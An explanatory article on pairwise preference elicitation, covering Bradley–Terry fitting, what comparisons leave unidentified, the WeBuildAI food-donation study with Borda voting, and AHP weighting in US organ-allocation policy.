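# Eliciting pairwise preferences from stakeholders: methods, number of comparisons, burden and bias

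## What does a pairwise comparison reveal about a person's values?

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they prefer. In its pairwise form, a researcher shows a person pairs of options, asks which is better in each pair, and then fits a formula to the answers. The formula scores every option, including those the person never saw, so a computer can rank them roughly as the person would. Psychologists have worked with paired comparisons since the 1920s. More recently, computer scientists have used them with stakeholders (the people a decision system affects and those who run it or know its field), hoping to build their values into the system.

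A single pairwise comparison shows only that the person chose one option over another on that occasion. Estimating how much they care about any particular feature of the options requires many comparisons and assumptions about how people choose.

### Two charities

412 Food Rescue is a nonprofit in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from grocery stores and other donors to charities. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a conflict in deciding which charity gets each donation. Sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers driving, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the needier charities lose out. At the time of the study, 20% of the recipient organizations were getting 70% of the donations. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations compared possible recipients on eight attributes, or measured features. Two attributes with invented numbers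 are enough to show how a comparison works.

| Charity | Poverty rate in its area | Driving time | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30 minutes | 2.3 |
| B | 20% | 10 minutes | 1.3 |
| C | 40% | 60 minutes | 1.4 |

The last column belongs to an imaginary volunteer for whom every ten percentage points of poverty count 0.8 in a charity's favor and every ten minutes of driving count 0.3 against it. Charity A then scores 4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.3 = 2.3. A rule of this kind is a linear utility. It multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds the results:

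u(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x is the list of an option's attributes and w is the list of weights. "Utility" means only a number that is higher for options the person prefers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) points out that using a utility function does not imply utilitarianism, since the function can also describe a person who judges patients by their past misbehavior. The fitted utility function is the value model.

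Few people can readily state the weights they give to different factors. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the usual reason for using comparisons instead, which is that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores. Lee and colleagues tried both methods on the same people, who gave more mixed reports. Comparisons familiarized participants with the problem and felt emotional to some because they brought real organizations to mind, while one volunteer found writing a scoring rule "robotic". Yet that volunteer had sometimes favored small charities and sometimes large ones in the comparisons, and decided only while writing the rule that size should not matter. Comparisons may well be easier, but that does not make them a more accurate record of what a person thinks, and the researchers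 suspected that each method draws out somewhat different beliefs.

A pairwise comparison gives evidence only about how a person weighs the attributes on which the two options differ. If a volunteer picks charity A, which has 20 points more poverty than charity B and takes 20 minutes longer to reach, that is evidence that the extra poverty outweighs the extra driving for them. Keswani and colleagues reproduce a question from a study of kidney allocation in which patient A has waited five years for a transplant, has three elderly dependents and works 10 hours a week, while patient B has waited one year, has no elderly dependents and works 30 hours. Both would gain 25 years of life, so whichever patient a participant picks, the answer gives no evidence about the weight they place on life-years.

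### From utility to probability

So far the volunteer always picks the charity with the higher utility. Real people waver, especially when two options are close. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by turning the difference between two utilities into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Charities A and B differ by 1, so the volunteer picks A 73% of the time. C and B differ by only 0.1, so the volunteer picks C over B 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. A gap of 3 would give 95%.

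Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a closely related model in 1927. In his account, a person perceives the strength of each option with some error and picks the one that seems stronger. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the result is Thurstone's model, often called Thurstone–Mosteller. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random influences, the result is Bradley–Terry. The choice rarely matters much, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. For a utility gap of 1, Bradley–Terry gives a 73% chance of picking the option with higher utility, and a normal curve with the same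 spread gives 71%. Lee and colleagues used the normal version for the food donations. Both versions assume that a person's errors depend only on the utility gap, and fatigue or inattention can easily make that assumption false.

### Fitting the weights

A researcher knows the answers and wants the weights, so the formula has to run backwards. Maximum likelihood is the standard way to do this: choose the weights under which the answers that the person actually gave would have been most probable. In a formula, the fitted weights are the w that maximizes

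Σ log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(x_chosen − x_rejected))) ]

where the sum runs over all the answers. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one answer. Statisticians will recognize logistic regression on the differences between the options.

Suppose the volunteer picks A over B, and then B over C. Weights of 0.8 and −0.3 give the first answer a probability of 73% and the second 47.5%, or about 35% for both together. Weights of 0.8 and −0.5 fit better, giving 65% and 71%, or 46% together, so driving apparently bothers this person more than the first weights implied. But doubling both weights, to 1.6 and −1.0, raises the joint probability to 66%. Tripling them raises it further, and because larger multiples continue to raise it, no pair of weights fits best.

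This happens whenever some set of weights reproduces every answer, and two answers are too few to rule that out. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure for an item that wins all its comparisons, where the estimated utility grows without bound. A penalty on large values can prevent this, as can a prior assumption about how large the values are likely to be. The problem tends to disappear with more answers, because people contradict themselves and then no set of weights fits every answer.

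Developers of language models fit reward models by the same method. A reward model is usually a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. This score replaces w·x, while the Bradley–Terry probability and the likelihood stay the same. Paid annotators, who need not have a stake in the outcome, provide most of the answers, and AI systems provide some. Participants in the food-donation study answered 40 to 50 questions in their first session, whereas the number of items to compare in machine learning can reach hundreds of thousands, according to Fang and colleagues.

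### What the answers leave open

Adding 100 to the utility of every charity changes neither the differences between them nor the predicted answers. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of utility, so software sets it by convention, for instance by making the utilities sum to zero. As a result, a comparison never shows whether an option is acceptable. A volunteer who thinks neither charity should get the food still has to pick one, and that answer can't be distinguished from any other.

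Choices made without noise don't reveal the scale of a person's utility. If the volunteer never wavered, weights of 0.8 and −0.3 would produce the same choices as weights of 8 and −3. A researcher could work out the exchange rate, about 27 minutes of driving for ten points of poverty, but not the size of either weight. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for comparisons between sequences of actions. Comparisons without noise reveal only an order. Comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise also reveal how large the differences are, because under the formula a person who picks A 73% of the time must have a utility gap of 1. An imperfect respondent is therefore more informative than a perfect one, although according to the paper this depends heavily on the exact form of the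 noise and on unlimited data.

The scale of the fitted weights is therefore partly an artifact of the assumption. Hensher and Greene, writing on choice models in economics, note that rescaling all the utilities by the same factor leaves the choices unchanged, which is why modelers set the variance of the noise to one. The fitted weights thus mix how much a person cares with how consistently the person answers. If a second volunteer makes the same trade-off between poverty and driving but with errors twice as large, the fit will give weights of roughly 0.4 and −0.15. These smaller weights don't mean that the second volunteer cares half as much about poverty. The ratio of the weights is the same for both people, so ratios are safer to compare.

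A person's preferences may also not fit any utility function. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. More commonly, a person decides by a rule, such as choosing the poorer charity unless the drive exceeds 45 minutes. When Keswani and colleagues simulated people who use short decision trees of this sort, linear models predicted their answers with relatively high error. The software still returns weights in such cases. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry fit then converges to the model whose probabilities are closest, on average, to the person's real ones, with each pair counted in proportion to how often it appears in the data. So when the model is wrong, a different selection of questions can yield different "values" for the same person.

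### Three tests of a useful model

Researchers use "accuracy" for more than one thing. Keswani and colleagues distinguish recovering a person's utility function from imitating the decisions that follow from it. Whoever runs the system has a further interest, which is to decide well. A value model can therefore face three tests:

- **Prediction:** the model correctly predicts answers that the researcher kept out of the fitting. The share it gets right is the held-out accuracy.
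- **Weights:** the fitted weights match the person's own, at least in their ratios.
- **Decision:** the option that the model ranks first is one that the person values about as highly as the best available.

Studies tend to report how well a model predicts a person's choices because prediction is the easiest to measure. Lee and colleagues had each participant build two models, one fitted to their comparisons and one they wrote themselves by giving points to attributes, and then tested both on 50 new comparisons. Across the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models averaged 83% accuracy and the handwritten ones 78%. The test slightly favored the fitted models, since many participants had retrained theirs last and it reflected their current thinking.

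Even so, five of the 15 people who chose between their two models preferred the handwritten one. One of them worked for a recipient organization. His fitted model had predicted 90% of his new answers and his handwritten one 76%, but he did not trust his case-by-case answers and thought policy should start from principles. The other four felt their own rules were better at weighing what mattered and leaving out what did not. A fitted model might, for example, favor larger organizations in a way its owner rejected. The weights test is therefore ambiguous, because a model may recover the weights behind a person's answers but not the weights the person would defend on reflection, and only the person can say which should count.

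A model can also predict a person's choices well with the wrong weights when two attributes are correlated. The food study included both poverty rate and household income, which tend to move together. If they were perfectly correlated, a model could put all the weight on income for a person who cares only about poverty, and no answer would reveal the error.

A model can also have the right weights and still predict poorly. If a model has the volunteer's weights exactly right, but every test question is as close as the one between B and C, it will predict only about 52.5% of the answers correctly. Low held-out accuracy may therefore mean a bad model or just hard questions, and high accuracy may be partly due to easy questions.

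Wrong weights often do no harm to decisions. Suppose the volunteer's true weights are 0.8 and −0.3, and the fitted model doubles the penalty for driving to −0.6. The model still picks A over B. It wrongly picks B over C, but the volunteer would barely notice the loss of 0.1 in utility. Skalse and colleagues argue more generally that recovering the exact function is often unnecessary for a given application, because every function that fits the data may lead to the same outcome. With other charities on the list, the same error in the weights could lose the volunteer more utility.

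Conversely, a model can predict well but serve its purpose badly, as reward models show most clearly. Developers mostly judge a reward model by the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. During training, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the responses the language model tends to write all get nearly the same score, the algorithm has almost no basis for favoring one over another, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for this reason, a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a language model arbitrarily more slowly than a much less accurate one. The paper's experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, agree with the theory.

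A simpler version of this problem could affect the food-donation system, which combines everyone's models into one ranking and shows the dispatcher the top twelve organizations. A model that does well on random pairs does so mostly by separating needy, nearby charities from well-off, distant ones. It could still order the top twelve little better than chance.

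## How is a comparison exercise with stakeholders run?

In the year-long food-donation study, Lee and colleagues used a procedure they call WeBuildAI. They recruited participants, chose the attributes, collected comparisons and fitted a model to each person's answers. They then let participants check those models against rules they had written themselves, and combined everyone's models into one ranking of charities for each donation. Decisions at every step, starting with the choice of participants, affect whose values end up in the system.

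### Choosing who takes part

Staff at 412 Food Rescue emailed their contact list of donors, volunteers and recipient organizations. The researchers answered replies in the order they arrived, asked about each person's experience to get a varied sample, and took no more than eight people from each of these three groups. The 23 participants were eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers, six donors and the three employees who oversee the matching of donations, counting a couple who answered together as one participant.

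All the participants were white except one, who was Asian. Of the 16 who filled in an optional survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. Lee and colleagues say that this reflects the makeup of Pittsburgh's volunteers and nonprofit staff, and that it results from relying on people to come forward. They planned to deliberately recruit minority participants in the next stage.

A more serious gap is that none of the food charities' clients took part. Clients generally don't know where the food comes from, so the researchers thought clients lacked the experience to judge effects on donors and drivers. For privacy reasons, 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, and some have no regular access to email or a phone. The charities' staff spoke for them instead.

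The practical obstacles are real, but the argument from experience is weaker. People can judge whether poverty should outweigh a longer drive without knowing about logistics, and clients have first-hand experience of the need that several of the attributes represent. Pantry staff also have an interest in getting food for their own pantry, yet the model is fitted as if every answer were a judgment of what benefits society.

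Stand-ins of this kind are common. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. Project leaders had chosen most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. One interviewee admitted starting with "the people we could easily contact" and leaving out the people the project most wanted to benefit. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, found a similar pattern in 37 projects. Researchers usually began recruitment, often through organizations, and left many details undocumented. The food study is one of the few in their collection that state whom they left out.

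Recruiting online avoids relying on one organization's contacts, but the participants have no particular connection to the decision. For example, the 2023 paper *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* describes an exercise on prioritizing COVID-19 patients that used real British data and participants from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

People also drop out. Fifteen of the 23 food-study participants completed all the individual sessions, and the other eight left early because their schedules or jobs changed. Four of the six donors left after the first session, but none of the staff did. The final system kept the models of those who left, so most of the donors' models are based on one hour of answers.

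### Deriving the attributes

The attributes came from an earlier set of interviews in which the organization's stakeholders explained what they thought a fair allocation was. They mentioned distance most often. Lee and colleagues kept the factors that came up frequently and for which reliable data existed. They left out an organization's type and address, because these might hint at the race, gender or age of its clients and prompt biased answers. Eight attributes remained:

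| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Travel time from donor to recipient | 0 to more than 60 minutes |
| Size of the recipient organization | 0 to 1,000 clients a month |
| Access to fresh food in the clients' area | normal, low or extremely low |
| Median household income in the area | $0 to more than $100,000 |
| Poverty rate in the area | 0 to 60% |
| Time since the last donation | 1 to 12 weeks, or never |
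| Donations in the last three months | 0 to 12 |
| Type of donation | common (bread, produce) or uncommon (such as meat or dairy) |

Participants can't use their answers to ask for something the designers left out. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, describe this problem in San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and an algorithm assigned places. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programs in low-resource neighborhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities. No ranking of the existing schools could express that. Robertson and Salehi suggest that families might weigh features of schools instead, but the community would then need to deliberate about which features to offer.

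Some values are hard to express even with a good list, because they concern the pattern of decisions rather than any single decision. Suppose two donations are coming and each must go to charity A or charity B. A volunteer mainly wants each charity to get one, but slightly favors A because a relative depends on it. When considering the first donation alone, the volunteer can't tell which choice would lead to an equal split, because that depends on where the second donation goes. The volunteer therefore chooses A because of the slight preference, and a model fitted to such answers sends both donations to A.

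This example follows one by Flanigan and Si (2026), who prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that no analysis of single-case comparisons can recover the weight of a value like this. The food study partly remedied this with two attributes that added a record of earlier donation decisions to each question, so a participant who wanted an even spread could favor the charity that had received less. Another remedy is to ask people to compare the results of whole policies.

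### Generating the pairs and designing the screen

A web application drew two imaginary recipients at random, with attribute values in ranges that matched real organizations. The researchers used census data to exclude improbable combinations, such as a very high income with a very high poverty rate, so that participants would not have to judge unrealistic places. The drawback is that income and poverty stay correlated.

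Participants saw the two recipients side by side and were asked which should get the donation. A separate page explained the attributes. Each participant answered 40 to 50 of these questions in a one-hour, in-person session while thinking aloud. Their comments helped explain the statistical results, because the models tended to predict badly for participants who said they were applying their rules inconsistently.

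A designer must also decide whether people may decline to choose. Flanigan and Si model two reasons someone might want to. In their model, a person adds up the considerations for each option separately. The person is indifferent if both totals are small, and torn if both are large and nearly equal. The Bradley–Terry formula treats these cases alike because it uses only the difference between the totals. Being torn seems to be common. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in the transcripts of 18 of 20 interviews about kidney allocation, in which each participant talked through three comparisons.

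In one of their simulations, undecided people had to choose and picked whichever candidate was more like themselves, while the fitting method assumed ordinary random error. The fitted rule lost 2.6% of the utility at stake on average and 39% in the worst case. In another simulation, people could report that they were undecided. With a moderate amount of indecision, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for standard forced choices (the largest possible error is 2). A single "undecided" button did almost as well as separate buttons for indifference and conflict.

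These simulated people reported indecision honestly and answered questions that an algorithm had picked to be informative. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press the button to avoid a difficult question. The gain in simulation is large enough to justify a trial of the button, but the size of the gain with real participants is unknown.

### Two routes to a model

The first method was to learn the weights from the comparisons. Lee and colleagues fitted a separate linear utility for each participant and tested it on the 14% of answers they had held back. They also tried more flexible formulas, since a single weight on size cannot express a preference for medium-sized organizations over both small and large ones, which several participants had. Adding squared terms captured such preferences better but slightly lowered overall accuracy, probably because there were more weights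 to estimate from the same few answers. More complicated polynomials did even worse.

For participants who took the type of donation into account, the researchers did improve accuracy by fitting one model for common donations and another for uncommon ones, even though each model was fitted to only about half of the person's answers.

The second route was to set the weights explicitly. In another session of about an hour, participants gave points to the different values of each attribute, and the recipient with the highest total would get the donation. Someone might give 20 points for a drive of under 15 minutes, 10 points for one of up to half an hour and none for a longer drive. Participants tried their rules on three to five comparisons from the web application and adjusted the points if they disliked the result.

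Thirteen people then chose to answer another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the researchers could refit their learned models. The two routes were not independent, because most people who completed the study had worked out an explicit rule before they gave the final answers used to fit their learned model.

### Letting people check their models

Before the third session, all participants answered the same 50 test comparisons. A researcher then showed them graphs of both models, labelled "Model X" and "Model Y", with the scores on a common scale. They reviewed how often each model had predicted the new answers, and every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Participants learned which model was which only after choosing one.

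Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model, many because it was their most recent model. Others thought it balanced the attributes more subtly, or preferred its smooth slopes to the steps in their own rules.

Comparisons made one employee think of day-to-day operations, and the model learned from them emphasized travel time, while the rule she wrote favored low-income areas. She liked that the written rule pushed beyond operational thinking, but she chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Someone who wanted the algorithm to correct current practice might reasonably have chosen the written rule.

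The 10–5 split is weak evidence that learned weights are better. The sample is small, and before choosing, participants saw the prediction scores, which were usually higher for the learned models. The check was still useful for individuals. One volunteer's learned model predicted only 56% of the new answers, barely above chance, while the same person's written rule predicted 80%.

### Combining the models in a vote

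For each donation, every participant's chosen model ranks all the eligible charities, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m charities, each ranking gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero for the last. The charity with the most points comes first.

Participants also helped decide how much each ranking should count. All but one thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The researchers divided each group's share equally among its members, so one employee had about eight times as much influence as one donor.

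The three charities from the earlier example show how the vote works. Charity A is in a poor area 30 minutes away, B is in a better-off area 10 minutes away, and C is in a poor area an hour away. Suppose that all members of a group agree, and that the staff and donors care more about driving than the others do:

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
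| Staff | 46 | B, A, C | 46 | 92 | 0 |
| Recipient organizations | 24 | A, C, B | 48 | 0 | 24 |
| Volunteers | 19 | A, C, B | 38 | 0 | 19 |
| Donors | 11 | B, A, C | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **143** | **114** | **43** |

Charity A wins because nobody ranks it last, even though 57 of the 100 votes put B first. The Borda rule rewards options that are broadly acceptable, but it can also make the order of two charities depend on whether a third is available, even one that nobody ranks first. If C is closed that day, B beats A by 57 points to 43.

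Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule because it is simple and robust to errors in the individual rankings. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a worst-case guarantee for the rule when votes are noisy. The Bradley–Terry formula multiplies each utility gap by a number β, and a higher β means less noise. In a very large electorate, the best option has at most β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) times the average utility of the Borda winner. For β = 5 that is about five times, which is a loose limit, and 23 models are far fewer than the very large electorate it assumes.

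Participants liked the Borda rule. Some called it democratic, and others were glad that every organization received a score. But three had trouble thinking of any alternative, so their approval is weak evidence of how Borda would compare with other voting rules.

### The effect on past donations

Lee and colleagues tested the combined model on 1,760 donations that 412 Food Rescue handled over five months in 2018, with 380 eligible recipient organizations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. The index was 68 under the human dispatchers and 42 under the combined model. The share of donations going to the half of the organizations that received least rose from about 5% to about 20%. The median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, so the more even distribution did not require longer drives.

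Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so much of the improvement in evenness may come from considering every organization, since dispatchers tended to remember those they had used recently. The participants' values show more clearly in where the food went. The dispatchers' choices had about the same mix of poverty rates as the full list of organizations, whereas the combined model favored poorer areas, raising the median poverty rate where food was sent from 18.3% to 21.6%.

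These results come from a simulation that included only some of the dispatchers' real constraints, such as opening hours and the kinds of food an organization handles. In practice, dispatchers make the final choice, so the effect would also depend on which suggestions they accept.

### How much say participants have

Most projects give participants much less influence. Only eight of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let stakeholders contribute to decisions about the model itself, such as its features or its objective. Of the 68 that elicited preferences or values, 57 consulted people just once. Delgado and colleagues conclude that when people train models to vote for them, their part is often "limited to providing training data" or to stepping in at one point in the training. People in the field interviewed for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) counted even contributing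 and moderating data as participation.

Companies have little reason to offer more. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, and found that firms involve stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons such as customer value and legal compliance.

In the food study, stakeholders suggested attributes, wrote rules, chose between models and set the voting shares, which is considerably more than labeling data. But 412 Food Rescue had already decided it wanted an algorithm, partly to relieve dispatchers who handled more than 100 donations on a busy day, and the researchers chose the final attributes. Robertson and Salehi cite the study as evidence that collecting preferences can build trust when stakeholders have relatively equal power and resources. That condition may roughly hold among donors,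 volunteers and staff, but it hardly extends to the clients.

A fitted model also reflects a person's views at only one moment. Delgado and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had used comparisons to design a system for allocating resources. Participants might begin by wanting resources close to home, then start to wonder as they answered whether they should also consider poverty and income. By the end, many had quite different priorities, and the researcher compared modeling them to "trying to hit a moving target." Lee and colleagues proposed exploring an open version of their system in which people could join at any time and update their models with new answers.

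## What should stakeholders be asked to compare?

Participants in the food-donation study compared charities because the algorithm had to choose between charities. Designers can ask for other kinds of comparison, and organ allocation offers the best examples. Researchers and officials in that field have asked people to compare two patients, two abstract criteria such as urgency and distance, or how two whole policies would affect everyone on the waiting list. What people compare determines which values they can express and what a policymaker can do with their answers.

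### Two patients

The kidney question in the first section is a typical comparison of patients. Such questions are concrete, and a model fitted to the answers can rank real patients directly.

A sensible answer to a comparison often depends on facts that aren't in the question. Suppose patient A will die within a month without a new heart and would live five more years with one. Patient B can wait a year and would live 15 more years with a transplant. Whether A should go first depends partly on B's chance of getting a later heart, which depends on the allocation policy. Participants are judging different cases if some assume that B will get the next heart and others assume that B will die waiting.

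In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that questions like this ask stakeholders to judge means, such as choosing between patients, when they should be judging ends, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list. They think a computer should work out which choices achieve those ends.

Hospitals also react to what a policy rewards. A companion paper by the same five researchers, *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026), describes the 2018 US heart rules, which gave high priority to patients on a balloon pump, a temporary device that supports the heart. The share of patients on a pump before their transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Some of those patients surely needed one,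 but doctors may have chosen the device partly to move patients up the list. Someone comparing two patients would reasonably read the pump as a sign of severe illness, but it becomes a less reliable sign once a rule rewards its use.

Comparisons between people can also set limits on an algorithm instead of giving it scores. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) asked 43 participants about pairs of people from a dataset on criminal reoffending. Participants could say that an algorithm should treat the two alike, that it should treat one at least as well as the other, or that they wanted no constraint. The learning algorithm then searched for the most accurate predictions that broke few of these constraints. Participants' ideas of fairness varied widely, and a small fraction of the constraints caused most of the conflict with accuracy. A transplant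 agency could use such answers to forbid certain orderings of patients, though it would still have to choose among the many policies that comply.

### Two criteria

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes US allocation policy, asked the public about criteria. Its older policies sort patients into classes by criteria such as urgency, blood type and distance from the donor. In 2018 its board decided to move every organ to "continuous distribution", in which each patient gets points on every criterion and the patient with the highest total comes first. This total is a linear utility, so someone has to supply the weights. To help set them, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1977.

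The designer of an AHP exercise arranges the decision as a hierarchy, with the goal at the top and the criteria beneath it. Participants then compare the criteria two at a time, saying which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). Comparing every pair of n criteria takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, or three for three criteria and 28 for eight.

Suppose a participant judges urgency (A) to be 3 times as important as survival after the transplant (B) and 5 times as important as a short distance (C), and judges B to be twice as important as C. The judgments go into a grid, with the reciprocals filling the other half:

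| | A | B | C | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| B: survival after transplant | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| C: short distance | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so row A's is ∛(1 × 3 × 5) = 2.47. Dividing each row's mean by the sum of all three means, 3.80, gives the weights. Saaty's original method uses the grid's principal eigenvector, which produces the same weights when there are three criteria.

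These judgments are slightly inconsistent. If A is 3 times as important as B, and B is twice as important as C, then A should be 6 times as important as C, but the participant said 5. The fitted weights give a ratio between the two, about 5.3. Saaty's consistency ratio compares the inconsistency in a set of judgments with that in random judgments. Here it is about 0.003, far below the customary limit of 0.1.

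To rank patients, the designer converts a patient's record on each criterion into a rating from 0 to 1 and applies the weights. A patient with ratings of 0.9 for urgency, 0.5 for survival and 0.2 for distance scores about 0.72.

AHP needs few answers because people state the size of each difference themselves. Its weakness is that "importance" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much each criterion can vary. The imaginary food volunteer from the first section counts ten percentage points of poverty as 0.8 and ten minutes of driving as 0.3. If poverty ranges from 0 to 60% and drives last up to an hour, the largest possible effects are 4.8 and 1.8, so poverty has 73% of the total importance. If drives can last two hours, poverty's share falls to 57%, even though the volunteer's values have not changed.

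Analysts ran into this problem when they estimated the weights implicit in the network's old lung policy. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that distance carried 81% of the weight when analysts compared a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, its share was far below 81%, though it was still the heaviest criterion.

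### Lungs, kidneys and hearts

Anyone could take part in the network's exercises through its website, and staff promoted the exercises at regional and committee meetings. The 2020 lung exercise drew 196 people. Of these, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were counted as patients, a group that included recipients' relatives. Participants took eight minutes on average. When each group of participants was weighted equally, priority for patients under 18 ranked first and efficient placement, which mostly meant a short distance, ranked last.

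Groups disagreed on some criteria. Only hospital professionals ranked medical urgency first. Staff of the organizations that recover organs from donors ranked priority for prior living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Between urgency and survival after a transplant, the old lung score gave urgency two-thirds of the weight, hospital professionals gave it 56%, and the general public gave it 36%. People within the same group also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show.

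The lung committee was to use the results, along with its own priorities and legal requirements, to choose policies for simulation. The new score took effect in March 2023, and the network has since changed it:

| Criterion | 2020 exercise | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival on the waiting list) | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
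| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Age under 18 | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Prior living donor | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The 2023 weights look broadly like the public's. In its own AHP exercise, the lung committee gave urgency 27% and survival 10%, but the final score weights them equally, which is closer to the public's view. Other evidence also went into the score, so this doesn't prove that the public exercise determined the weights. The final score also measures survival over five years, whereas participants judged it over one year, which some of them called too short in their comments.

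The 2026 change shows that people can learn little about the consequences of a weight on distance from the weight itself. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that federal officials had found more lungs going to patients out of the official order, and that this rise coincided with the new score. As an emergency measure, the board raised the weight on placement efficiency to 15%, hoping that shorter trips and fewer competing hospitals would make the order easier to follow. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, the lung committee unanimously opposed this, fearing more deaths among the most urgent patients. The 2020 participants had ranked efficiency last, but they could hardly have foreseen how the weight they gave it would affect compliance with the official order.

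In the 2022 kidney exercise, the network described the criteria as types of patient, such as "a very nearby candidate". Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, reports 431 participants, of whom 65% worked at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients and 1% were members of the public. Medical urgency, defined as a patient who can no longer get dialysis, ranked first, and the nearby patient ranked last. Four days after the exercise opened, the network reworded the description of the nearby patient to make clear that the other patient was a very long flight away. Participants who responded before the change may have imagined a much smaller difference in distance.

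Larkin gives the results both unadjusted and with six groups weighted equally. The unadjusted results mostly reflect the preferences of hospital professionals. In the weighted results, about four members of the public together have as much influence as about 280 hospital professionals. No weighting can make a sample like this representative, and both reports warn that the exercises are not public opinion surveys.

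The heart exercise of 2024 was the largest, with 702 responses. They came from 396 hospital professionals, 138 patients and caregivers, 90 staff of organ recovery organizations, 66 members of the public and 12 laboratory professionals (Messick, 2024, *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*). All five groups ranked the criteria in the same order. Medical urgency got 37.4% overall, priority for children 23.7% and priority for prior living donors 14.1%. Priority for nearby patients came last, at 2.8% to 3.6% in every group.

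The heart committee had expected distance and survival after the transplant to score higher, and members suggested that distance might need more weight than participants gave it. They attributed the unexpectedly high weight for living donors to the many patients and caregivers who took part. Messick's figures don't support that explanation, because patients and hospital professionals both gave this criterion a weight of 13.8%.

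The network planned to use the weights in mathematical optimization and then in simulations. OPTN (2024) told the public that the results were advisory and that the committee would make the policy. According to a committee summary from OPTN (2025), the federal agency that oversees the network paused new work on continuous distribution from July 1, 2025, while the network dealt with organs allocated out of order. In October 2026, Zilberstein and colleagues still described the new system as under consideration for hearts.

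### The critique of the network's method

Anagnostides and colleagues object first that participants have reasons to misstate their values. A small rural hospital gains if organs travel further and a large urban one loses, so staff at each may give answers that favour their own hospital. Patients may exaggerate the importance of whatever would help them. If a participant wants distance to count for 10% and expects everyone else to say 5%, reporting 30% will bring the average closer to 10%.

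The network's figures show no consistent sign of this. In the lung exercise, staff who arrange the placement of organs gave efficient placement more weight than any other group, which may reflect self-interest or experience. But in the heart exercise, the same profession gave the nearby patient the least weight of any group. The published figures do not separate rural from urban hospitals, so they cannot be used to test the critics' main example.

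The second objection is that stakeholders are told to treat everything else as equal, but criteria often move together, which makes it hard to judge one in isolation. A participant in the kidney exercise made this point about comparing children with adults whose kidneys were likely to last. Children already tend to survive longer after a transplant, so someone who favors the child may be counting survival twice.

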